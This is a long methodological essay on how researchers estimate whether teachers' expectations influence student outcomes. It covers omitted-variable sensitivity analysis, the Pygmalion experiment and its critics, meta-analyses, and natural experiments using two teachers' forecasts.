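The measure of the expectation is noisy too. A teacher who ticks a box on a five-point scale reports a belief only roughly, and might tick a different box the next day. Suppose the expectation in the worked example has a reliability of 0.83, the figure for the scale in the Flemish study. Noise then makes up 0.17 of the variation in measured expectations. Past achievement cannot explain that noise, so all of it remains in the 0.51 of the variation that the regression uses. A third of the variation the regression uses is therefore noise rather than differences in belief. With a perfect measure of the expectation, the path would be 0.20 instead of 0.147.

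Researchers can also underestimate influence by controlling for variables that the expectation itself changes. Papageorge and colleagues find evidence that tenth-grade teachers' expectations raise students' grades, time spent on homework and own expectations two years later. These are steps by which a teacher's belief could lead to a college degree. A regression that held them fixed would compare students with the same grades, homework time and expectations, so it would miss the part of the influence that worked through those changes. Suppose, in the worked example, that the whole 0.147 is influence, that a rise of one standard deviation in expectation increases effort by 0.30 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of effort adds 0.25 to the June score. Controlling for effort would remove 0.30 × 0.25, or 0.075, and leave about half of the true effect.

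Motivation or effort is a proper control only if researchers measure it before the teacher could affect it. The German study's mid-year interviews came too late for this. Papageorge and colleagues controlled for ninth-grade grades, which were already fixed when the tenth-grade teachers formed their opinions.

Controlling for a test of achievement can also remove part of the teacher's influence if the test is taken after the expectation forms. Suppose an expectation formed in August has already raised October scores by 0.10 standard deviations, and about 65% of any difference in October lasts until June. A regression that controls for the October score attributes about 0.065 standard deviations of the teacher's influence on June scores to past achievement.

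When earlier teachers shaped last year's score and a new teacher's opinion partly repeats theirs, the researcher should still control for that score to find out what the new teacher's belief adds. The resulting path estimates only one year's effect. It leaves out whatever a child has already lost through several years of low expectations, because last year's score already reflects that loss.

Omitted variables can also make the path understate influence. Suppose parents hire tutors for children who are struggling in ways that last year's test did not show. The teacher may notice the struggle and expect less, while the tutoring raises the June score. Then d is positive and δ is negative. If d is 0.20 and δ is −0.30, the estimate is 0.06 too low.

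The path coefficient is not, in general, an upper limit on influence. It comes closest to being an upper limit on a single year's effect when expectations are measured well, the controls were measured before teachers could act on their beliefs, and most of the omitted facts lead teachers to expect more of students who will do better.

The errors do not cancel out. Noise in the controls can produce an apparent effect where none exists, whereas noise in the expectation can weaken the estimate of a real effect but cannot create a false one if the controls are perfectly measured. In the worked example, the corrected path would be zero if the past-achievement test had a reliability of 0.875, no matter how noisy the measure of the expectation was.

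### How strong an omitted variable would have to be

Researchers cannot measure the effect of a variable they don't have, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to change their conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett describe the omitted variable by two shares:

- R²(E,U), the share of the variation in expectations left over after X that U explains
- R²(Y,U), the share of the variation in outcomes left over after E and X that U explains

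The error from leaving U out then has the size

|error| = √[ R²(Y,U) · R²(E,U) / (1 − R²(E,U)) ] × (standard deviation of leftover Y / standard deviation of leftover E)

This restates the omitted-variable formula without depending on the units of U, so nobody has to choose a scale for motivation. The formula also covers several omitted variables, since their combined error cannot exceed that of a single variable with the same two shares.

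To reduce this to one number, Cinelli and Hazlett suppose that both shares are equal and ask how large they must be to bring the estimate to zero. They call the answer the robustness value:

RV = ½ · [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²], where f = |t| / √df

Here t is the estimated path divided by its standard error, and df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of students minus the number of predictors. Most regression tables give enough information to calculate both, so readers can work out the robustness value themselves when a study does not report it, as will often be the case. In three leading political science journals in 2017, Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 papers that made causal claims by a clearly described method other than a randomized experiment. Only four of them included a formal sensitivity analysis.

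The correlations in the worked example are enough to find f without a sample size. After past achievement, the expectation explains 2.5 percent of the remaining variation in June scores. The value of f² is this share divided by the rest, 0.0252 / 0.9748 = 0.0259. Then

RV = ½ · [√(0.0007 + 0.1034) − 0.0259] ≈ 0.15

An omitted variable would remove the whole estimate if it explained 15 percent of the remaining variation in both expectations and outcomes, but not if it explained less than 15 percent of each. If it explained more than 15 percent of one and less than 15 percent of the other, the full formula would be needed to determine whether it was strong enough. The motivation variable in the earlier example is just strong enough, because it explains 26 percent of the remaining variation in outcomes, though only 9 percent of the remaining variation in expectations. A variable that explained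 all the remaining variation in outcomes would need to explain only 2.5 percent of the remaining variation in expectations to remove the estimate.

More students would not raise the robustness value of the estimate itself, because sample size has no effect on this kind of error. Sample size does affect the threshold at which the result would stop being statistically significant, which is about 10 percent with 1,500 students. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, a 2026 paper, extends the approach to causes that vary only between groups, which would suit a study of teachers who hold one expectation for a whole class.

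### Deciding whether 15 percent is a lot

One way to judge how strong an unmeasured predictor would have to be is to compare it with the measured ones. In the worked example, past achievement correlates at 0.70 with expectations and 0.75 with outcomes, while motivation could account for the whole estimate with correlations of 0.21 and 0.35. An unmeasured fact could therefore be a much weaker predictor than past achievement and still account for the estimate, and a teacher who spends every school day with a student could easily know such a fact.

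Measurement error in the past-achievement test gives a second comparison. In the example with a reliability of 0.85 and no influence, the omitted variable is the part of true ability that the test misses. It explains about 13 percent of the remaining variation in expectations and 14 percent of that in outcomes. A robustness value of 0.15 is therefore barely more than an ordinary test's measurement error alone could account for. *Long Story Short* (2021) similarly judges that leftover variation in people's true income could plausibly overturn an estimate of how strongly demand responds to price. The robustness values for that estimate were only 1 to 2 percent.

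A similar robustness value can be reassuring in another setting. Cinelli and Hazlett used a survey of refugees from Darfur to estimate how being injured in an attack on one's village affected attitudes toward peace. The robustness value was 13.9 percent, slightly lower than in the worked example. But bombing was crude, and the attackers knew almost nothing about individual villagers. Because of sexual violence against women, gender was the most likely influence on who was harmed within a village. An omitted variable as strong as gender would explain 12 percent of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1 percent of the remaining variation in injury, which is not enough to reduce the estimate to zero. The case for a real effect depends on the attackers knowing little about the people they harmed, and teachers know a great deal about the students they judge.

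The Luxembourg study allows a rough check on how much protection a high robustness value gives. For occupational status, the path of 0.38 with childhood intelligence as the only control has a robustness value of about 0.31, based on the published correlations. Although that value looks much safer than 0.15, the path fell to 0.13 with the full set of controls, all of which a school might have on file. Some of that fall may be over-control, but a realistic set of variables could still remove most of an estimate with a robustness value of 0.31.

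Assuming that an omitted variable would explain the same two shares as a measured one can seriously understate the error, as Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett warn in *sensemakr*, a guide to software for these analyses. They provide corrected bounds. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) reports that some earlier methods can give wrong answers when the controls are correlated with the omitted variable. In schools they usually are, since motivated students tend to have better records.

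Many researchers use a less formal check, adding controls one group at a time. If the model explains much more of the outcome while the coefficient hardly moves, they conclude that further omissions would not matter much either. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (2022) calls this "folk wisdom". It examines a formal measure of how strong omitted variables must be to bring an effect to zero, and shows that whenever a result looks safe by this measure, much weaker omitted variables could still reverse the effect's sign. Researchers also have no general reason to expect the variables they measured to resemble the ones they missed, a caution that *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) finds throughout the literature on formal sensitivity analysis.

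The robustness value measures how strong an omitted variable must be to change the conclusion, assuming that the regression would be correct once it included that variable. It does not correct a model that controls for a consequence of the expectation, or recover influence hidden by a noisy measure of belief. It also cannot show whether an omitted variable that strong exists. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that data alone cannot even rule out zero error. Two researchers could therefore accept every number in the worked example and still disagree about whether the teacher had any influence, if one thinks that teachers know little of importance beyond the test scores and the other thinks that they know a great deal.

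*Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, notes that using such measures usually requires a direct judgment about how large the error could plausibly be. Researchers can inform that judgment by asking teachers what they base their expectations on and then measuring those things before the school year begins. They can avoid much of the difficulty by finding or creating differences in expectations that arise by chance and are unrelated to the student.

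## Experiments that plant an expectation at random

When a coin toss decides which students a teacher hears good news about, the result depends on how far the news changes the teacher's mind. Write ΔE for the difference that it makes between the teacher's average expectations of the chosen students and of the others, and ΔX and ΔU for the differences between these groups in measured and unmeasured predictors. From the earlier equation for the outcome,

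difference in average outcome = b·ΔE + c·ΔX + d·ΔU + chance

Random assignment makes ΔX and ΔU zero on average, which leaves b·ΔE, the influence of the expectation multiplied by the change in belief.

In a small experiment, ΔX and ΔU can still be far from zero. With groups of 7 and 48 students, the averages of any trait typically differ by chance by about 0.4 standard deviations, or 6 points on an ordinary IQ scale. Another problem is that b·ΔE will be zero if teachers ignore the news, even if a real belief would strongly affect the students. Both problems arise in the best-known experiment of this kind.

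### The Pygmalion experiment

In May 1964, children at an elementary school in South San Francisco took a test that their teachers were told was the Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition, which could identify children about to spurt ahead intellectually. It was actually Flanagan's Tests of General Ability, a standard IQ test with a verbal and a reasoning part, which the researchers chose because teachers were unlikely to recognize it. *Unfinished Pygmalion* (Snow, 1969) describes the procedure. The school had one fast, one medium and one slow reading class in each of six grades. That fall, each of the 18 teachers received a list of one to nine children in their class who would supposedly spurt. The children took the test again in January 1965, May 1965 and May 1966, and the main analysis compared their scores from May 1964 and May 1965.

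The names came from a random draw. Rosenthal and Jacobson (1966), in *Teachers' Expectancies*, reported that an average of 20 percent of the children in each class were on the lists, and that these children gained significantly more IQ points than their classmates. The fuller account by Rosenthal and Jacobson, in *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, gives the gains by grade:

| Grade | Named children | Their gain | Other children | Their gain | Difference |
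|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 48 | 12.0 | +15.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 47 | 7.0 | +9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 40 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 49 | 2.2 | +3.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 26 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 45 | 10.7 | −0.7 |
| All | 65 | 12.2 | 255 | 8.4 | +3.8 |

An overall difference this large in the predicted direction would occur by chance about 2 times in 100. The 19 named children in first and second grade accounted for almost nine-tenths of the total advantage, calculated by multiplying each grade's difference by its number of named children. Nearly half of those 19 gained at least 20 points, compared with about a fifth of the other children in their grades. Most of the advantage was in reasoning, where the named children across the school gained 7 points more than the others. On the verbal part they gained only 2 points more, which could easily have been luck.

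### What the critics found in the scores

The youngest children's reasoning scores were also the least believable. Each reasoning question, as illustrated in Scientific American (1968), showed a row of drawings, and the child marked the one that broke the rule the others followed. When tested at the end of kindergarten, the first-graders had an average reasoning IQ of 58. Thorndike (1968), in a review of the book, estimated how many correct answers that score implied. An IQ of 58 at age six corresponds to a mental age of three and a half, which was below the bottom of the test's published tables, so he extrapolated and got about 2 correct answers. A child who marked drawings at random would get 5 or 6. He concluded that the pretest was worthless at this age.

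Snow obtained the original data and found more scores of this kind. The 19 unnamed children in the slow first-grade class had an average reasoning IQ of 31. One child scored 17 on the first reasoning test and then 148, 110 and 112. Another child's four verbal scores were 183, 166, 221 and 168, although the test had no norms above 160 or below 60. The same problem appears in Rosenthal and Jacobson's own tables, where the unnamed children in the first two grades gained an average of 27 reasoning points in a year without any prediction about them.

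Random assignment remains valid even with a bad test, because the test's errors are equally likely to affect named and unnamed children. But the errors increase the role of chance. The gains in reasoning had a standard deviation of about 26 points, twice that of the gains in total IQ, so a few odd scores in a small group could produce a large difference. Jussim lists five named children whose scores went from 17 to 110, 18 to 122, 133 to 202, 111 to 208 and 113 to 211. He reports that the difference between the groups disappears without these five.

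The first two of the five match reasoning scores that Snow published. Together the five children gained 461 points. If the other three are also reasoning scores, removing these children lowers the named children's average reasoning gain from 22.9 to about 17.1 points. The children who were not named gained 15.7 on average, so the named children's advantage shrinks from 7.1 points to about 1.4.

Dropping extreme gains from only one group is unfair because the other group had strange scores too. A fairer rule excludes every score outside the range of 60 to 160 that the test was built for. Collins's *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophesies* reports, citing Jussim and Harber's review, that the effect also disappears under this rule. Even this rule could remove some real gains at the top of the scale, but a finding that depends on scores the test could not validly produce is weak evidence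 for a change in intelligence.

Random assignment also cannot prevent a teacher's expectation from affecting the measurement. The teachers had seen the lists and gave the tests themselves. Thorndike suggested that they might have coached the named children, and that young children's scores on a group test depend heavily on their willingness to try the questions. Coaching would be closer to perceptual bias than to influence, because it would raise the score without any lasting change in the child. Extra willingness to try would be a real effect of the teacher's expectation, but not an effect on intelligence.

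These critics objected to the claim about IQ, but none of them claimed that teachers' expectations have no effect. Thorndike (1969) thought that an effect would be clearest in skills that children learn mainly at school, such as reading and arithmetic. Snow (1995), in *Pygmalion and Intelligence?*, agreed that expectations can influence teaching and learning at least sometimes.

### Replications, and two readings of 345 studies

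Rosenthal repeated the experiment with Judy Evans in two schools in a small Midwestern town. The children came from middle-class families and had an average pretest IQ of 105, compared with 98 in the original school. The study appeared in 1969, after *Pygmalion in the Classroom* had reported its preliminary results in a footnote. The named children had no advantage in total or verbal IQ. In reasoning, the named boys gained over 16 points, compared with less than 9 for the other boys, but the named girls gained just over 5, compared with about 15 for the other girls. In the original school, only the girls had benefited in reasoning.

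Rosenthal and Jacobson calculated that chance would produce such a reversal only 4 times in 100,000 and offered no ready explanation for it. The calculation probably understated how often chance would do so, though boys and girls in the two communities may have responded in opposite ways. The calculation assumed that scores varied about equally in every group, but Snow found that in the first two grades of the original school, the variance in one group was often 20 or more times that in the other.

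Claiborn (1969) also failed to replicate the original result. After two months, the children he had named to their teachers showed no relative gains, and observers saw no clear change in how the teachers treated them.

In 1978, Rosenthal and the statistician Donald Rubin reviewed 345 studies of interpersonal expectations in classrooms, workplaces and laboratories. The average effect was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.30, and about a third of the studies had found a statistically significant effect. As Jussim recounts, critics took the other two-thirds as a sign that the phenomenon was unreliable and probably did not exist. Supporters replied that if there were no effect, only about 5 percent of the studies would have found a significant one.

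The supporters were right that the effect exists. For chance alone to produce about 115 significant results at a rate of 5 percent, researchers would have had to run about 2,300 studies, and the review would have had to miss nearly 2,000 of them. Small studies of a real effect would also produce a success rate of one-third. If the true correlation were 0.30 in every study and each had about 27 participants, roughly a third would reach significance.

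The size of the effect is less certain. Selective publication has probably raised the average, as it seems to have done for path models. The average also combines very different outcomes. A correlation of 0.30 corresponds to a gap of about 0.63 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, but a 1980 review by Mary Lee Smith found average gaps of 0.38 for school achievement and only 0.16 for IQ. The larger gap for achievement fits Thorndike's prediction about skills that schools teach, and the small gap for IQ means that the 0.30 average lends little support to the original claim about IQ.

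### Whether the teachers believed the news

Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, examined why some IQ experiments had succeeded and others had failed. A teacher who has taught a child for months already has an opinion, and a researcher's list of names may not change it. In one of the failed replications, by Jose and Cody, 61 percent of the teachers said afterwards that they had not expected the children to improve as a result of the test information. Some explained that they already knew what the children could do.

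Raudenbush therefore recorded how many weeks teachers in 18 experiments had spent with their classes before hearing the planted information. Effects are in standard deviations of IQ.

| Weeks of contact beforehand | Experiments | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 |

The average effect over all 18 experiments was 0.11, but the effect was about 5 IQ points when teachers had not yet met the children and zero when they knew them well. The original experiment, with one week of contact, had an effect of 0.21. The Evans replication, with three weeks, had an effect of −0.04, and Claiborn's, with 24 weeks, had an effect of −0.13.

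The results by grade add to the evidence. Among experiments with two weeks of contact or less, the effect was 0.31 in first and second grade, 0.04 in third to sixth grade, and 0.25 in seventh grade. The effect's return in seventh grade counts against the explanation that young children are more impressionable. Raudenbush suggests that children acquire a reputation in their elementary school, so their next teacher knows something about them before the first day. In seventh grade, many moved to a junior high school where nobody knew them. However, the seventh-grade figure comes from only three comparisons.

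One reason for caution about the overall pattern is that Raudenbush got the idea from five early studies, and four of them are among the 18 on which he tested it. Leaving those four out makes little difference, as the remaining experiments average about 0.23 with two weeks of contact or less and −0.02 with more. Another reason is that larger experiments tended to find smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.36 between sample size and effect. When Raudenbush weighted the experiments by size, the overall effect was no longer significant, but the relation with weeks of contact remained after an adjustment for sample size.

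Nobody assigned the weeks of contact at random, so this comparison between experiments has the same weakness as a comparison between ordinary classrooms. Raudenbush notes that researchers who reached teachers early often made the planted information more convincing in other ways. One falsified past grades and earlier teachers' ratings as well as IQ scores. In another experiment, the school principal met teachers individually to stress the importance of the false IQ results. These differences could explain part of the pattern, but they would do so by making teachers more likely to believe the information, which supports the same general conclusion.

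Raudenbush used the same experiments to examine whether teachers' coaching explained the effect. Pellegrini and Hicks had tested this directly in 1972. The effect was 0.85 when the person giving the IQ test knew which children were supposed to be promising, and 0.19 when the tester did not know. Across the experiments with little prior contact, the average was 0.34 with informed testers and 0.21 with blind ones. Without the 0.85, the other three experiments with informed testers average 0.17, slightly less than those with blind testers. A blind tester seems to reduce the effect in some experiments without eliminating it in general. Blinding takes few extra resources, so researchers have little excuse for omitting it.

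### From being told to believing

The difference in outcomes between named and unnamed children measures the effect of telling the teacher something, b·ΔE. To estimate b, the researcher must also ask teachers what they expect of each child, and divide:

b = difference in average outcome / difference in average expectation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planted news raises teachers' expectations of the named children by 0.4 standard deviations and their June scores by 0.06. Dividing 0.06 by 0.4 gives an effect of 0.15 standard deviations in scores for each standard deviation of expectation. That is in the middle of the range that path models usually give, although 0.06 looks small by itself. A typical experiment would miss a gap of 0.06. A researcher would need about 8,700 students to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it without a pretest, or about 3,800 with a pretest that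 correlates at 0.75 with the outcome.

The division also bears on why studies of natural expectations find coefficients of 0.1 to 0.2, lower than the 0.30 that Rosenthal and Rubin found in experiments. Jussim thinks the most likely reason is that natural expectations are often accurate. But accuracy changes the share of the correlation that is due to influence, and need not change b itself. The two figures are also in different units. The 0.30 describes the effect of whatever change in belief the experimenters achieved, while a path coefficient describes the effect of a change of one standard deviation. If a typical experiment moved beliefs by two standard deviations, a gap of 0.63 standard deviations between groups would mean an effect of about 0.31 per standard deviation of belief. If it moved them by four, the effect would be about 0.16. Without belief checks, nobody can tell which is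 closer.

Economists call the random assignment an instrument, meaning that it changes the expectation and is assumed to affect the outcome only through it. The assumption fails if teachers coach the named children on the test because they think the researchers want to see gains. The ratio then counts the effect of the coaching as an effect of the teachers' beliefs. The ratio is also unreliable when the news hardly changes anyone's mind, because dividing by a number near zero magnifies chance differences. And it describes only beliefs that the news could shift, so a teacher who has firm opinions and ignores the list contributes nothing to the estimate.

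Timing also matters for the belief check. Jose and Cody surveyed their teachers at the end of the experiment, when a teacher whose named pupils had not improved might well deny ever having expected them to. Checking within days of giving teachers the names avoids this problem, but the questions may remind them of a list they would otherwise have forgotten.

The original experiment does badly by this standard. Snow points out that the teachers could not remember the names on their lists and reported hardly having glanced at them. Perhaps a brief look shaped a first impression that lasted after the teacher forgot where it came from, as Raudenbush's account would allow. But if supporters accept a success in which the teachers barely recalled what they were told, they cannot easily dismiss the failed replications because teachers did not believe it. To prevent this selective reasoning, researchers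 need to plan belief checks in advance and report them for every experiment, successful or not.

### Two recent classroom studies

Hu and Qian (2025), in *Correlations and comparisons of teacher expectations achievement motivation academic achievement and creativity*, report that they randomly assigned junior high school teachers in China to hear that their students had high or low potential, and that a semester later students in the high group scored 0.32 standard deviations better in examinations. The sample was 583 students, but the paper does not give the number of teachers, who were the unit of assignment.

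Students with the same teacher are all affected by that teacher's skill, so their scores are not independent observations. If classes had 40 students and a fifth of the variation in scores lay between classes (both figures are invented), 583 students would provide about as much information as 66 students assigned individually. With only a few teachers in each group, one unusually good teacher could produce the whole difference between the groups.

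A larger doubt concerns the examination scores, which Hu and Qian standardized within each class, setting every class's average to zero. If each teacher heard the same thing about a whole class, as the description implies, the high and low groups would have the same average, and the difference of 0.32 could not appear. They also report that the improvement was 1.62 greater in township schools. If that is in standard deviations, it would move a student from the middle of the distribution to about the 95th percentile in one semester, far more than any credible estimate of the effect of expectations.

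Their main path model does not use the random assignment either. It predicts achievement from students' ratings of how their teachers treat them, such as whether the teacher encourages them to ask questions. Doing well may itself lead a student to rate the teacher more warmly, so the model's coefficient of 0.33 is open to the same objections as any other correlation with missing predictors.

In *Exploring the impact of teacher expectations on student behavior and academic performance*, Jin, Zhou and Li (2026) tried to change teachers' expectations through training. Over 12 weeks, 78 primary school teachers with low expectations learned techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, such as testing their negative thoughts about a student against the evidence. The trained teachers' expectations rose, and the share of students scoring above 80 on tests increased from 40 to 76 percent.

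This was not a randomized experiment. The comparison group was 37 teachers who already had high expectations, so the groups differed in expectations from the start, and probably in their students too. Some of the rise in expectations would have happened without any training, because the questionnaire had a test–retest correlation of only 0.79. A teacher who scores one standard deviation below average will typically score 0.79 standard deviations below average the next time. The number of teachers is also puzzling, since 115 teachers for 356 students in 10 classrooms is more than 11 teachers per classroom.

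The study avoided one common fault by having trained observers, rather than the teachers, record the students' behavior. But the program also had teachers try out new ways of teaching and solve specific classroom problems. Even with random assignment, better teaching alone, rather than changed expectations, could have improved the results. A stronger design would train a random half of the low-expectation teachers first, compare them with the half still waiting, and give both halves the same practical help with teaching.

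### What a planted expectation leaves open

An experiment can't show how often teachers form inaccurate expectations on their own, because the experimenter decides what the teacher hears. Estimates of that come from ordinary classrooms and depend on where researchers set the cutoff between accurate and inaccurate. Trusz (2017), in *Four mediation models of teacher expectancy effects on students' outcomes*, cites a Dutch study in which expectations were accurate for 33 percent of students, too high for 34 percent and too low for 33 percent. In the German first-grade study, about two-thirds or more were classified as accurate.

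An experiment also cannot show how much of an ordinary correlation comes from influence and how much from accuracy, and its estimate of b may not apply to the errors teachers make on their own. Teachers form those errors gradually and can correct them when a child does unexpectedly well, but they may find it harder to abandon a prediction with Harvard's name on it. Raudenbush considers this difference the main weakness of the experiments and suggests asking teachers to take part knowingly in efforts to raise their expectations.

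Most researchers have planted only favorable beliefs. According to an account that Collins quotes, Rosenthal and Jacobson decided for ethical reasons not to label any children as unintelligent. If the hypothesis is right, a teacher who is told that a child has little potential will teach that child less, so the experiment would harm the child. Hu and Qian's design exposed whole classes to this risk for a semester that ended in real examinations. Because most researchers have avoided the risk, experiments have produced much less evidence about the damage from low expectations than about the benefit of high ones.

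Favorable news can also do harm. A teacher who gives more time to the named children may have less for the rest, which would widen the gap without any overall gain. The unnamed children might instead benefit. Rosenthal and Jacobson noticed how much these children had gained and wondered whether taking part in an experiment was good for everyone. Assigning whole classrooms avoids such spillovers but requires many more teachers. In every version, the researchers deceive the teachers. Discover's *Being Honest About the Pygmalion Effect* reports that teachers at the original school learned only afterwards that the test was an ordinary one and the names had been chosen at random.

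### The balanced placebo design

A planted expectation is false or arbitrary by design, so the experiments above vary the belief but not the facts. An ordinary placebo trial varies the drug, but everyone thinks they may be taking it, so the trial isolates the chemical effect and reveals little about the effect of believing. The balanced placebo design, also from drug research, varies both the belief and the drug. In a study of alcohol, for example, some people are told they are getting alcohol and others that they are getting a soft drink, and only some of the people in each group get alcohol, which makes four groups in all.

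Marlatt, Demming and Reid used it in *Loss of Control Drinking in Alcoholics* (1973) to test the idea that the chemical action of a first drink sets off an uncontrollable craving. They studied 32 alcoholic men who were still drinking and 32 social drinkers. After a first drink, each man took part in what he thought was a taste test and could drink as much as he liked. The alcoholic men, eight in each group, drank roughly these average amounts, in fluid ounces:

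| | Drink contained vodka | Drink was only tonic |
|---|---|---|
| Told it was vodka and tonic | 22 | 24 |
| Told it was only tonic | 10 | 11 |

The effect of belief is the difference between the row averages, 23 − 10.5 = 12.5 ounces. The effect of the alcohol is the difference between the column averages, 16 − 17.5 = −1.5 ounces. The men drank more than twice as much when they thought they were drinking vodka, and the vodka itself made no clear difference. Social drinkers drank less overall but also responded to what they were told. Comparing the vodka's effect in the two rows also shows whether that effect depends on belief. The effect was −2 ounces in one row and −1 in the other, so there was little sign that it did.

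In this study, the perceiver and the target are the same person, but a researcher could use the same layout with teachers by giving them favorable or unfavorable reports about students whose actual records are strong or weak. Comparing rows would estimate influence, and comparing columns would estimate how much the students' real differences matter regardless of what the teacher hears. The layout could also be used with AI models, by crossing what a model expects with what it stands to gain.

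The deception has to work in every group. Vodka is hard to taste in tonic, but someone who drinks enough of it will feel drunk even if told it is plain tonic, and someone given plain tonic but told it contains vodka will notice that he doesn't feel drunk. The design therefore works best at low doses, where the alcohol's own effect is hardest to detect. Similarly, a teacher told that a failing student is brilliant has reason to doubt it, and the doubt will grow with every week of lessons.

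## Natural experiments with disagreeing and unusually optimistic teachers

Because planted expectations may not work like the ones teachers form themselves, economists have searched ordinary school records for differences in teachers' own expectations that are unrelated to the student. Such differences can arise when two teachers disagree about the same student, or when a student happens to get a teacher who expects a lot of everyone. The difference has to come from the teacher, because if it comes from the student, the estimate will again reflect the accuracy of expectations as well as their influence.

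### Two forecasts for each student

Papageorge and colleagues used a national survey of American students who were in tenth grade in 2002. Each student's math teacher and English teacher predicted how far the student would go in school. For 6,060 students, the data include both predictions, the control variables and the student's education ten years later. The teachers expected a four-year college degree for about 64 percent of these students, and 45 percent completed one. The two teachers disagreed about 21 percent of the students, most often over whether someone who started college would finish.

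The researchers regressed college completion on both forecasts at once. The math teacher's forecast is meant to stand in for everything that both teachers know about the student and the survey missed. If the remaining disagreement is a matter of chance, the coefficient on the English teacher's forecast should measure influence, and the same reasoning applies with the teachers reversed. The coefficients fell as the researchers added controls:

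| Controls | English teacher's forecast | Math teacher's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None, one forecast at a time | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| The other teacher's forecast | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Also teacher characteristics | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Also family background | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Also ninth-grade grades | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Also the student's school (preferred) | 0.14 | 0.13 |

If the last row measures influence, a teacher who switches from not expecting a degree to expecting one raises the student's chance of completing college by 13 or 14 percentage points. Few teachers change their minds that much. A 10 to 20 point increase in a teacher's confidence would raise the student's chance by about 1.4 to 2.8 points. Education Next's *The Power of Teacher Expectations*, a short account by two of the researchers, gives the example of a teacher whose confidence in a student rises from 70 to 90 percent, which would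 raise the completion rate from 45 to about 48 percent. The survey recorded only the level of education each teacher expected, so these smaller estimates assume that the effect is proportional to the change in confidence.

In standard deviations, the preferred coefficients are both about 0.13, within the range of 0.1 to 0.2 that Jussim reports for path models.

### Why a second forecast does not remove accuracy

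Two teachers' forecasts can work like readings from two unreliable thermometers. If one thermometer reads 39 degrees and the other 37, the child is more likely to have a fever than a child for whom both read 37, although neither thermometer can cause a fever. Each reading adds information to the other, even though the disagreement between them is pure chance.

Let A be everything about the student that affects college completion and that both teachers can see, which I will call ability for short. Each forecast is a noisy reading of it:

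E₁ = A + noise₁

E₂ = A + noise₂

Suppose that neither forecast has any influence, so that Y = d·A + other causes. Take the variance of A as 1 and the variance of each teacher's noise as s². Each forecast then has a variance of 1 + s², a covariance of 1 with the other forecast, and a covariance of d with the outcome. The two forecasts are equally good, so the regression gives both the same coefficient, g, which must satisfy

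d = g·(1 + s²) + g·1

and therefore

g = d / (2 + s²)

This is above zero whenever ability matters. With only one forecast in the regression, the coefficient would be d / (1 + s²), so adding the other teacher's forecast lowers the estimate but doesn't fully remove the contribution of accuracy. The second forecast is a noisy control, like the unreliable tests in the earlier section on missing and poorly measured predictors.

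We can check the model against the published figures. Both teachers expected a degree for 53 percent of the students, which implies that the two forecasts correlate at 0.55. In the model that correlation equals 1 / (1 + s²), so s² is 0.82. One forecast alone has a coefficient of 0.48, so d is 0.48 × 1.82, or 0.87. With both forecasts in the regression, each should have a coefficient of 0.87 / 2.82, or 0.31, which matches the table. The fall from 0.48 to 0.31 is therefore what we would see if teachers had no influence. It is not evidence against influence either, because any two equally good predictors with a correlation of 0.55 would show the same fall.

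The later rows are lower because the controls capture part of ability directly. In a separate regression, family income, race, ninth-grade grades, school and teacher characteristics explained about 44 percent of the variation in forecasts. If real ability makes up 55 percent of that variation and noise the other 45, the controls leave 11 percent as ability that the teachers saw and the survey missed. The expected coefficient without any influence is then

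0.87 × 0.11 / (2 × 0.11 + 0.45) = 0.14

This matches the preferred estimates, but the calculation is rough. It treats yes-or-no forecasts as continuous and assumes that the ability the controls miss matters as much as the ability they capture. Papageorge and colleagues also say their preferred model includes two standardized tests. If those tests raised the explained share to 48 percent, the expected coefficient would fall to about 0.10, and influence could explain some of the result. But accuracy alone could plausibly explain most of it.

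Using only the students whose teachers disagreed avoids this bias. The comparison is between students for whom only the English teacher expected a degree and students for whom only the math teacher did. If the two teachers are equally accurate, the two groups should have the same average ability. But if the teachers also have equal influence, the groups should have the same completion rate, because every student has one teacher who expected a degree and one who did not. The comparison can therefore show only whether one kind of teacher has more influence than the other.

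Disagreements are more useful for studying how teachers form expectations. When a white and a black teacher judged the same black student, the white teacher was 9 percentage points less likely to expect the student to earn a college degree, according to Education Next. Differences among students cannot explain this gap, because both teachers judged the same student. The finding holds whether or not the teachers' expectations affected anyone.

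### Searching for causes of disagreement

Papageorge and colleagues most directly tested the concern that one teacher might have private knowledge about a student. If only the English teacher knows that a student has a learning disability, controlling for the math teacher's forecast will not account for it. They checked whether teachers disagreed more often about students whose reading and math scores were far apart, who had been bullied or in a fight, or whose parents suspected an undiagnosed disability. None of these facts clearly predicted disagreement. Teachers' reports of how attentive the student was in class did predict it, but adding some of these reports to the main regression left the coefficients unchanged.

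These checks make private knowledge a less likely explanation, but they do not address the thermometer problem, which arises whenever teachers make chance errors. Even if teachers' disagreements were random, the coefficients would still partly reflect the accuracy of their expectations.

The researchers also used instruments, including the average of a teacher's forecasts for other students. The idea comes from research on courts, where some judges give longer sentences than others for similar crimes. If a teacher expects a lot of everyone, this student's forecast should be higher for a reason unrelated to the student. But in *Appendices for “Teacher Expectations Matter”*, Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang report that among students at the same school, those whose teachers expected more of other students received lower forecasts.

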